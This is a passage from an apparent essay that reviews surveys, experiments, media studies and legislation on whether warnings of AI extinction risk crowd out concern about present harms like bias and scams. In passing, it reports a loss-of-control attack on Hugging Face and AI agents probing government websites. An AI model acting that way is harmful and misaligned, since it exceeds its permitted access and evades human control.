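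In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capability, meaning how likely AI was to cause a given harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third experiment included all three questions.

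The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction. The increases matter because it would mean little that people's other concerns stayed the same if they had ignored the headlines.

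The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading no headlines.

| Experiment | What people rated | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
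| 3 | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

P is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. But someone who tests 20 false hypotheses can expect about one to be significant by chance, and Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. The adjusted figures correct for this.

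Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that is clearly significant after correction. If existential warnings strongly displaced concern about present harms, most of the changes would be decreases. But the increases were smaller in the third and largest experiment, and none of those was significant after correction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore overstates the results when it concludes that existential warnings clearly increase concern about immediate harms.

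### The one result that went the other way

In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on average, as if 42 in every 100 had taken one point off their rating. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049.

Corrections like this one are meant to keep researchers from reporting chance results as real effects. When researchers claim that there is no effect, a strict correction instead makes their claim easier to support, because a fall is less likely to count as significant. The fall here was easily significant before correction.

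Hoes and Gilardi asked more people the same question in the third experiment and found a small rise of 0.11 points, so they had good reason not to give much weight to the fall in the second. Still, judging from the published figures, the two results differ by more than would normally be expected by chance. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms instead of all of them. Either difference could have affected the result, or the fall could have been due to chance. A simple average of the two experiments gives a small fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

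### How large a fall the third experiment could have missed

Failing to find a fall doesn't show that there wasn't one. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is a better guide and can be calculated from the published numbers. With a P of 0.45, the estimate of 0.11 is about three-quarters of a standard error from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15. The interval extends almost two standard errors either way, from about −0.18 to +0.40.

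That range includes a fall of 0.1, equivalent to one person in ten lowering their rating by a point, but a fall as large as the one in the second experiment is well outside it. The same calculation for likelihood gives a range of about −0.18 to +0.32. The third experiment's results therefore make a large drop in concern unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

Each person took part only once, so the experiments also can't show whether a small drop would wear off within hours or build up over months of similar news.

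A small drop in concern is harder to detect because the control group read nothing. The comparison therefore combines the effect of reading about catastrophe with the effect of reading about AI at all. Five stories about powerful machines might make every kind of AI harm seem a little more plausible, which could hide a small drop in concern about bias or scams. Comparing the existential group with people who had read neutral stories about AI would help separate the two effects.

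ChatGPT's rewriting made the groups easier to compare, but it also removed much of what makes a real warning striking. A headline in a survey lacks the force of Coxon's post, which came from a named insider who had just given up his job and often reached people through a friend.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in paid research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for gender and ideology, but they weren't a random sample of either country. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. However, people who don't use research websites might have reacted differently, and they may well have been less familiar with AI in early 2024.

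The three main ratings also don't measure how worried participants feel. A person can think AI is very likely to cost jobs without worrying about it. Participants gave existential risks and present harms about the same score for impact, which is odd if the score measures how bad the outcome would be. Perhaps the scale's upper limit hid the difference, since anyone who gives mass unemployment a nine can rate the end of humanity only one point higher.

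In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes put the conclusion more cautiously than the title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her wording fits the evidence well. The third experiment was partly a replication of the first two, but no independent team seems to have published a replication by early October 2026. All three experiments took place two years before the Hugging Face attack, when people warning of existential risk had much less to cite.

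### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one problem, they worry less about others. She used the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The recession that began in 2008 seemed to support it, because people in Britain and the United States became less concerned about climate change as their economies shrank.

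Tests of this idea often mix up worry, attention and priority. Worry is how much a danger bothers someone. Attention is how much they think, read or talk about it. Priority is what they would deal with first if they couldn't deal with everything. Someone whose child breaks a leg is still worried about the mortgage, but probably won't think about it that afternoon and will put off calling the bank.

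COVID-19 let researchers test whether a sudden new worry reduces concern about an existing one. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, about three months into the UK's lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

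The survey respondents may have paid less attention to climate change during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in the months after it began. The people tweeting weren't the people in the survey, but it seems plausible that the country talked less about climate change without thinking it less serious.

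The priority people gave to the environment seems to have fallen too. *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* (Beiser-McGrath, 2022) used a much larger British panel, surveyed in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 to 10 between economic growth and protecting the environment, the average answer moved about a quarter of a point towards growth. The share of people who named climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue also fell, by about one percentage point. These changes are small, but the panel was large enough to make them clear.

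Despite its title, this study is mainly about priority. People can name only one most important issue, so anyone who switches to the pandemic has to drop the issue they would have named before, however much they still worry about it. The results are therefore quite compatible with Evensen and colleagues'. However, the first survey in Evensen and colleagues' study came before most of the large climate protests of 2019, and the first in Beiser-McGrath's came after them. Concern could have risen during the protests and fallen back during the pandemic, in which case surveys taken only in April 2019 and June 2020 would show no change.

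*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) compared worry and attention directly in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The researchers conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. The study provides some of the best evidence against the simplest form of the finite pool of worry idea, and Weber, who proposed the idea, was one of the researchers. An earlier poster by Sisco (2020) reports that attention to terrorism also fell.

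Other results fit this division less well. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed a panel of 7,998 people in Norway and found a small decrease in concern about climate change. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 cases surged. The pattern was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, which might mean that people adjust to a new threat and their older worries return. But if the most anxious users switched to tweeting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if nobody had become less worried about climate change.

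A fall in priority can also happen without a limited supply of emotion. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival explanation called rational prioritization, in which people weigh several dangers and deliberately put the slow ones aside while they deal with an emergency. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years could decide that algorithmic bias can wait, yet still think it just as unjust as before. Critics of existential warnings would find this explanation no more comforting, but they would have to respond to it differently, by arguing about how likely the catastrophe is or pointing out that both problems can be addressed at the same time.

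### War and climate worry in Ukraine

In a wartime survey in Ukraine, people whose lives the war had changed completely were more likely to be highly worried about climate-related weather than people it had affected relatively little, the opposite of what we would expect if worry were finite. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed the telephone survey of 2,014 adults, conducted in autumn 2023, about a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. Just over half said the war had changed their lives completely. Of these, 56 percent were highly worried about experiencing severe weather linked to climate change in the next three years, compared with 44 percent of those who said the war had affected them relatively little.

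After adjusting for age, sex and region, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times as high in the group most affected by the war. (This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that people were 2.35 times as likely to worry, as the percentages show.) They suggest that severe experiences may make people more alert to other dangers, perhaps because they have seen how easily the systems they rely on can fail.

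This is strong evidence against the idea that one terrible worry stops people from worrying about other things, but weaker evidence that the war increased worry about the climate. The survey took place once, and the same people were not surveyed before the war. Anxious people may report more worry on both questions. Some respondents may also have had trouble separating climate change from the environmental damage of the war, such as the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam.

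Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe an experiment by Genschel and colleagues that is more relevant to the question of what to lead with. It found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it was only about the climate. So mentioning another threat can reduce support for a cause, at least while people are answering a survey. But in a separate experiment in Germany, the war in Ukraine did not reduce people's willingness to support climate action.

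One worry is probably less likely to displace another with AI than in these cases, because AI's various dangers can all add to the same mistrust of the technology. Familiar worries may also be harder to displace. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, and misinformation and job losses may have a similar place among worries about AI. Worry about a harm that few people have heard of, such as bias in software that screens tenants, might be easier to displace, and averaging worry across present harms could hide that drop.

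### Why worries can rise together and still compete

Surveys consistently find that people who worry about one AI danger tend to worry about the others. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which publishes online tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A single factor, which looks like general concern about AI, accounted for about half the variation in people's answers.

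Respondents were most concerned about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. Superintelligence ranked 13th, although the average respondent was still at least "somewhat concerned" about it. The list didn't include bioweapons, so the survey can't show whether people who fear an engineered pandemic also worry about scams.

A correlation across people doesn't show whether AI worries compete, because it doesn't measure how one person's existing worries change when they gain a new one. In a hypothetical example, three people rate their worries out of ten before and after reading about extinction.

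| Person | Present harms, before | Extinction, before | Present harms, after | Extinction, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose Ana worries more than Ben about both present harms and extinction, and Ben worries more than Cara. Each has a fixed amount of worry, and a warning about extinction shifts one point of it from present harms to extinction. The two worries are perfectly correlated across the three people before and after the warning, even though each person now worries less about present harms. The correlation shows only that some people worry more overall than others. It may not even show that, because some people give high answers to whatever a survey asks.

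The same problem affects a finding from an earlier study of 539 young people in Britain, described in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025). Those who often worried about climate change also worried more often about the economy, politics and their relationships. But when Ogunbode and colleagues reanalysed the data, climate worry outweighed the other worries for only about 14 percent of them, so a person can worry often about a danger and still worry more about several other things.

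One study found both patterns. In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, randomly assigned Americans to a short survey about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw the same list of six kinds of research that the government might fund, three for each threat, and ticked those they supported. People surveyed about the virus ticked an average of 0.61 climate items, compared with 1.00 among people surveyed about climate change. Yet people who supported more research on one threat also tended to support more on the other (correlation 0.41).

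Thinking about one threat shifted people's choices towards it, even though supporters of action on the two threats were often the same people. Bostrom and colleagues had no group that answered questions about neither threat, so the virus survey may have reduced support for climate research, or the climate survey may have increased it. They also asked about policy, not worry. After answering nine questions about a virus, people would naturally tick the boxes about viruses.

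The Clearer Thinking survey could provide a better test. Each person read about the 16 concerns in random order, so some rated bias before reading about superintelligence and others rated it afterwards. If thinking about superintelligence reduces worry about present harms, the second group should give bias lower scores. With about 400 people, the comparison would detect only a fairly large effect.

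Travis M. reports a different experiment from the same survey. About half the participants saw one-sentence definitions, and the rest also saw longer descriptions with examples, including a warning that a superintelligence could mean "the end of all life on earth". The longer versions raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. People may have already made up their minds about AI, which could also explain why headlines about extinction left concern about present harms mostly unchanged. If so, the headline experiments would show that those concerns are stable, but not that people can take on any number of new ones.

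### Making people choose

The harms people would address first may not be the ones they worry about most, and knowing their priorities is often more useful to a campaigner or legislator. In their first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank the possible effects of AI and asked about signing a petition for responsible AI development. Their article doesn't report those results, but their data are public. If people ranked bias lower, that would be good evidence that they would deal with it later, though it wouldn't show that they worry about it less.

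A fuller test would follow the same people for several weeks, with one group regularly receiving news about catastrophic AI risk and another receiving neutral news about AI. Researchers could ask how worried people were about present harms, record which stories they chose to read, and have them divide £100 between a charity that works on extinction risk and one that helps victims of AI scams. If the studies of COVID-19 are a good guide, worry about scams would hold up better than reading about them or donating to help victims. Such a study would still not answer the question about institutions, a limit that Freire and colleagues also note in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

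There is also very little evidence on whether worry about present harms reduces worry about catastrophe. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that existential warnings could leave concern about present harms intact while news of present harms reduces concern about extinction. That would be a serious problem for Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy of starting with everyday harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, so researchers could use their public data for a first test.

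## Do catastrophic warnings change what governments and the press attend to?

Catastrophic warnings can take up time that legislators could spend on AI's present harms, even if headlines about extinction leave individual concern about those harms largely intact, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest. During the 2023–2024 Congress, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that 21 people testified and that the recordings come to 15 hours. Senators couldn't use the time they spent on engineered viruses to discuss hiring software.

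These limits are flexible, though. A committee can schedule an extra hearing, and an editor can take space from sports coverage. Limited time and space mean that one issue can displace another, but they don't determine which issue gets displaced.

### Competing for a place on the agenda

Agenda-setting research studies how issues come to seem important. In the founding study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared their answers with what their news sources had emphasised. The two matched almost exactly. In 1992 Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum version of the theory, in which the public agenda has room for only a few issues, so a new one displaces another. He tested it on the Gulf War, a recession and the US budget deficit.

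Politicians also influence the press. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, cites research showing that national media often set the public agenda in countries such as Britain and Canada, but that elite politics and editors' choices influence each other. If a newspaper covers the risk of extinction from AI in May and a minister mentions it in June, the coverage may have prompted the minister, or reporters may have heard what the minister was planning.

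A warning about extinction could draw attention to every AI harm if governments and the press treat AI as a single issue. If they treat bias and extinction as separate issues, the two compete for attention. The warning could also take attention from issues unrelated to AI. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI appeared in about 10 percent of stories between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2 percent. That doesn't show that AI displaced climate coverage, which might have been just as thin without it.

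### What the press covered

Trippenbach and colleagues think the 2023 extinction statement attracted more press and public attention than any other warning of its kind, but existential risk still made up a small part of AI news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 16,312 reported at least one negative effect. Existential risks, including loss of control, came up in 7.2 percent of that group, compared with about 25 percent for economic risks such as job losses, 13.6 percent for privacy and 13 percent for discrimination. Existential risks came up in less than 3 percent of all the articles collected.

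The figures are rough, partly because an AI model sorted the harms, and in some categories more than a third of its labels didn't match those of human coders. The researchers put advice on building biological weapons under "content safety", so the 7.2 percent leaves out part of one of the main catastrophic threats. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls. A count of articles doesn't distinguish a front-page lead from an inside-page column, and an average over almost three years would hide a surge in the spring of 2023. Extinction could therefore have dominated coverage for a month, or on the pages that legislators read, even though it did not dominate the total.

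The differences between outlets are harder to reconcile with displacement. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent of articles against 6.8). If coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of discrimination, right-leaning outlets would presumably cover discrimination less. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found the opposite among American outlets: 36.1 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9 percent in left-leaning ones. But right-leaning outlets complained about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match. The number of discrimination stories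 can therefore rise without much benefit to the people whom critics of extinction warnings have in mind.

Researchers would need to code the same newspapers in the same way before and after the warnings to show that coverage of present harms fell. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, provide the first half of that comparison. They analysed 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, all from the year before generative AI took off, and found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. A later study of three newspapers, described in University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change were common, but it used a different method, so the two studies can't establish a trend.

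Enthusiastic coverage of AI, such as stories about product launches and funding rounds, may take more space from present harms than catastrophic warnings do. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" of AI.

The figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly measure shares of coverage, not numbers of stories. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news stories, had recorded more incidents by October 2025 than in all of 2024. Reports of discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use rose. The fall in discrimination reports does not clearly show the decline that critics predicted, because it could mean fewer incidents or fewer reporters looking for them, and much of the malicious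 use consists of scams and deepfakes, which are also present harms. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and finds that some gained share, some rose and then fell, and others lost share. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026), a media-monitoring report on 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026, describes a shift in coverage from AI as a "productivity tool" to AI as "strategic infrastructure". The topics it examines closely include military uses and a backlash among young people.

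### Searches, followers and grants after the 2023 warnings

A forum analysis from late 2023 examined more directly whether attention to existential risk had drawn attention or money away from present harms. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates, grants to groups that work on present harms, and the parallel with environmentalism. The author concluded that this had probably not happened so far, but called each strand of evidence weak by itself.

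The search data are the most detailed. The author estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, after accounting for general interest in AI. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the size of a topic's normal ups and downs. The ranges are 95 percent intervals. The last column compares the months after the spring 2023 warnings with the months between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings.

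| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| Autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |

Searches about copyright rose a lot, yet the model estimates that interest in existential risk held them down. Both could be true, because authors and artists were suing AI companies that year, which gave people a new reason to look up copyright, and searches might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. The forum author names copyright as the only possible exception among present harms, but the interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero, so there are arguably two exceptions, both small.

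The estimates are valid only if no hidden cause affects both kinds of search, and Bender's row shows how this assumption can fail. The dispute over the March 2023 pause letter would have led people to search Google for both her and existential risk. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time, so the extinction debate may well have given its critics a bigger audience. The follower gains don't show whether that audience learned anything about biased algorithms.

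Grants for work on AI's present harms also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times the annual rate of its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often take months to decide, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. A correlation over half a year can suggest that funding did not suddenly collapse, but it can't detect a gradual shift.

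Swoboda and colleagues also conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", but they rely partly on this same analysis, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that fairness stayed at around 40 percent of AI ethics papers between 2020 and 2025, and privacy at about 22 percent. AI safety research changed much more. Work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers, mainly because the share studying how models work shrank. Fairness evidently didn't lose ground to other ethics topics, but these shares don't measure whether ethics as a whole lost researchers to safety, as critics fear.

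### What legislators talked about

Parliaments have paid more attention to AI's effect on jobs since the warnings began. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18 to 33.8 percent. That works out to about 19 speeches on AI and work per 10,000 in 2023, and 57 in early 2026. Other AI speeches also increased, from about 87 to 113 per 10,000, so neither group replaced the other.

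Chueri and Törnberg recorded what legislators wanted to do about AI and work. Investment and faster adoption made up 55 percent of the proposals, regulation or restriction 22 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out just over 2 percent. Governing parties favored adoption more than opposition parties did. Campaigners for workers' rights seem to have more to fear from ministers who want economic growth than from ministers concerned about superintelligence. However, the study didn't count speeches about extinction, it covered debates in the main chamber but not in committees, and its data end before Coxon's resignation.

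American state governments show even less sign of being preoccupied with AI escaping human control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research papers on how people interact with computers. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human values came up in 48 percent of the papers but in none of the committee reports. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the reports.

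White House concern about immediate harms and catastrophic risks rose and fell together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most dangerous uses of powerful models. The order was long enough to have room for both, unlike a newspaper's front page. President Trump rescinded all of it in January 2025, so people concerned with either kind of harm lost the gains they had made under it.

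### Britain's change of name

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers called the summit a missed opportunity in an open letter, citing harms such as workers being fired by an algorithm and people being unfairly profiled for loans. The organisers had said that national governments and existing international talks were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. That division of labour is sensible if those governments and talks do deal with them.

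Catastrophic warnings very probably shaped this agenda. A summit on AI in early 2022 would hardly have included a session on loss of control. But the government promised that the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the same event, would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

In February 2025 a Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Bias did lose its place, as critics had predicted, but the timing makes warnings of extinction a poor explanation. The institute's remit included bias in 2023, under the Conservatives, when those warnings were most prominent. Labour removed it more than a year later. Three days before the announcement, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration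 on inclusive AI in Paris, where the US vice president attacked "ideological bias" in AI systems. This sequence of events suggests that Labour dropped the word "bias" to help attract investment and maintain good relations with Washington, though ministers may have had other reasons.

The warnings may still have made the change easier to defend. The government justified the narrower remit by pointing to the "most serious risks", a standard by which bias ranks below bioweapons. Yet the renamed institute also got a team on criminal misuse, whose work includes fraud and child sexual abuse. Those harms are already happening, so the new remit divides security from fairness more than it divides future harms from present ones.

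What happened to two promises in Labour's 2024 manifesto further weakens the claim that catastrophic warnings draw attention away from present harms. The manifesto promised binding rules for companies that build the most powerful models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the deepfake ban in 2025, but ControlAI was still campaigning for the binding rules in 2026.

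### California's two kinds of law

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws of both kinds. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* covers the ones on frontier AI, the most advanced models. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* covers the others, which include a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

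California's decisions a year earlier might have suggested the opposite, that catastrophic risk took priority over harms to workers. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss staff. His objection to SB 7, however, was that it was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless software, and employers had lobbied against it. He also signed a law on companion chatbots that October, so he was evidently willing to act on present harms when employers objected less.

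Warnings of catastrophe must have contributed to SB 53, since the law contains a definition of catastrophic risk. They explain less about which bills survive. Much of the industry fought SB 1047, which failed in 2024, whereas Gizmodo's headline suggests that companies were comfortable with the 2026 bills. Plausibly, warnings brought the subject to legislators' attention, and companies then influenced how strict the law would be. Coxon can't have affected the wording of the 2026 bills, because he resigned after the legislature's end-of-August deadline for passing bills in even-numbered years. At most, he could have made Newsom more willing to sign them.

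### Europe's delay

The European Union looks like the strongest case for displacement, because it delayed protections for people such as job applicants but not its rules on catastrophic risk. Its AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of those duties were due in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began in August 2026, as scheduled. Those rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with weapons and loss of control.

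However, the delay had little to do with extinction. The high-risk rules depend on detailed technical standards, which were late, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Politicians had also become anxious about falling behind American and Chinese companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The duties for those models still took effect a few weeks later, with the help of a code of practice that the Commission had just published, so there was less left to postpone when it proposed the delay in November.

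The two sets of rules also don't divide neatly between present and future harms. Developers of general-purpose models must respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, as critics of extinction warnings had wanted. The amendments that delayed the high-risk duties also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which suggests that lawmakers still cared about present harms.

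Attention to powerful models could still have displaced other work inside the Commission. If the same officials had to finish both the code for general-purpose models and the guidance on high-risk systems, work on the code may have delayed the guidance, and that delay would not show up in speeches or votes.

### Records that could settle it

Staff records would be the best evidence on that point. The Commission could disclose how many people worked on the code and on the guidance each month, and whether anyone moved from one to the other. In Britain, researchers would want the AI Security Institute's headcount by team from 2023 onwards and the equality and data protection regulators' spending on algorithmic discrimination. If the institute's bias researchers moved to biosecurity, that would support the critics, whereas moves to the equality regulator would fit the division of labour that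 the organisers of Bletchley described.

Staffing numbers need a comparison to show whether catastrophic warnings drew resources away from other work. For example, a regulator with 20 people working on discrimination might, after a year of alarming headlines, hire 30 people to test models for biological dangers while its discrimination team shrinks to 15. If a similar regulator that hired nobody for biology also went from 20 to 16 because of government-wide budget cuts, then the cuts probably account for four of the first regulator's five lost posts and the new priority for only one. A critic who saw only the first regulator would attribute all five to the new priority.

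For California, the useful records are lobbying disclosures and lists of the bills that committees quietly dropped. Bills on workplace surveillance or tenant screening might have died because legislators spent the session on frontier AI, or because employers and landlords opposed them. The disclosures would show who spent money to stop them.

Hearings are the easiest to study because most are public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* starts from a table of everyone who testified in the six Senate hearings. A follow-up could measure how long senators spent on each harm, then compare the weeks before and after an unscheduled warning. Coxon's resignation would have been a good candidate in a quieter month, but in September 2026 OpenAI also released Astra, disclosed that its agents had probed government websites, and paused the training of its latest models. Researchers would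 struggle to tell which of these events had changed what Congress discussed.

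## What makes an AI threat seem real or remote

A warning can get a hearing in Congress even when most people who hear about it feel that the threat doesn't concern them. Psychological distance has four parts (time, place, likelihood and relevance to oneself), and a threat can seem close in some of them and distant in others. For example, someone may be certain that hackers will bring down a bank this year but also that her own bank will be safe.

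Cyberattacks probably seem the most real of the four threats, because they already happen. A biological attack is harder to rank, because anyone who remembers COVID-19 can picture a disease spreading through their own town but may not believe that a stranger with a chatbot could start it. Loss of control seemed hypothetical to most people until the attack on Hugging Face, and even then the victim was a company that few people outside the software industry use. Recursive self-improvement probably seems the most remote, because it takes place inside a few laboratories and doesn't hurt anyone directly. Nobody seems to have measured all four threats on these scales, so this order is a guess.

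The usual explanation of why distance matters is construal-level theory, which holds that people think about distant things abstractly and close things concretely. A year before a friend's wedding, you might think about love and celebration, but the night before, you might think about what to wear. If the theory is right, people will think about extinction abstractly as long as it feels far off.

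However, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, tested this prediction on 11,775 people and found very little support for it. They measured whether people described actions by their purpose or by the steps involved. Distance in time changed the answers by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in an earlier experiment, and the effects of place and likelihood were even smaller. Defenders of the theory reply in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, and they report a new study that does find an effect of time. The dispute is about how people think about distant things, so a threat that feels close could be more persuasive whichever side is right.

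### Does a closer threat lead to action?

Climate campaigners have often tried to make climate change feel closer, for example by talking about extra hot days in the listener's town instead of polar bears. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* and concluded that this doesn't reliably increase action.

In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell describes a review of research on how distant climate change seems to people. In 27 opinion polls from around the world, most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Those who saw it as more distant were not consistently less active, and in some studies people who thought it affected faraway places were more willing to support action. The reviewers also examined 30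 studies and found very little evidence that trying to make climate change seem closer increased climate action. For instance, people who watched videos about local damage had the same intentions as people who watched videos about damage elsewhere.

A later experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries compared 11 ways of changing climate beliefs and behaviour. According to *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, reducing psychological distance strengthened beliefs the most, though only by 2.3 percent. None of the 11 made people put more effort into a task that led to tree planting. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, which favours reducing distance, points out that writing a letter to someone in a future generation also reduces a kind of distance. That method raised support for climate policy by 2.6 percent,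 the most of the 11.

These results may not apply fully to AI. If most people already think climate change is close, a message can do little to make it seem closer. Extinction by AI probably feels much further off, so a message could change people's minds more. But the climate studies are a good reason not to assume that people who come to believe in a threat will act on it.

### Why people rejected the extinction statement

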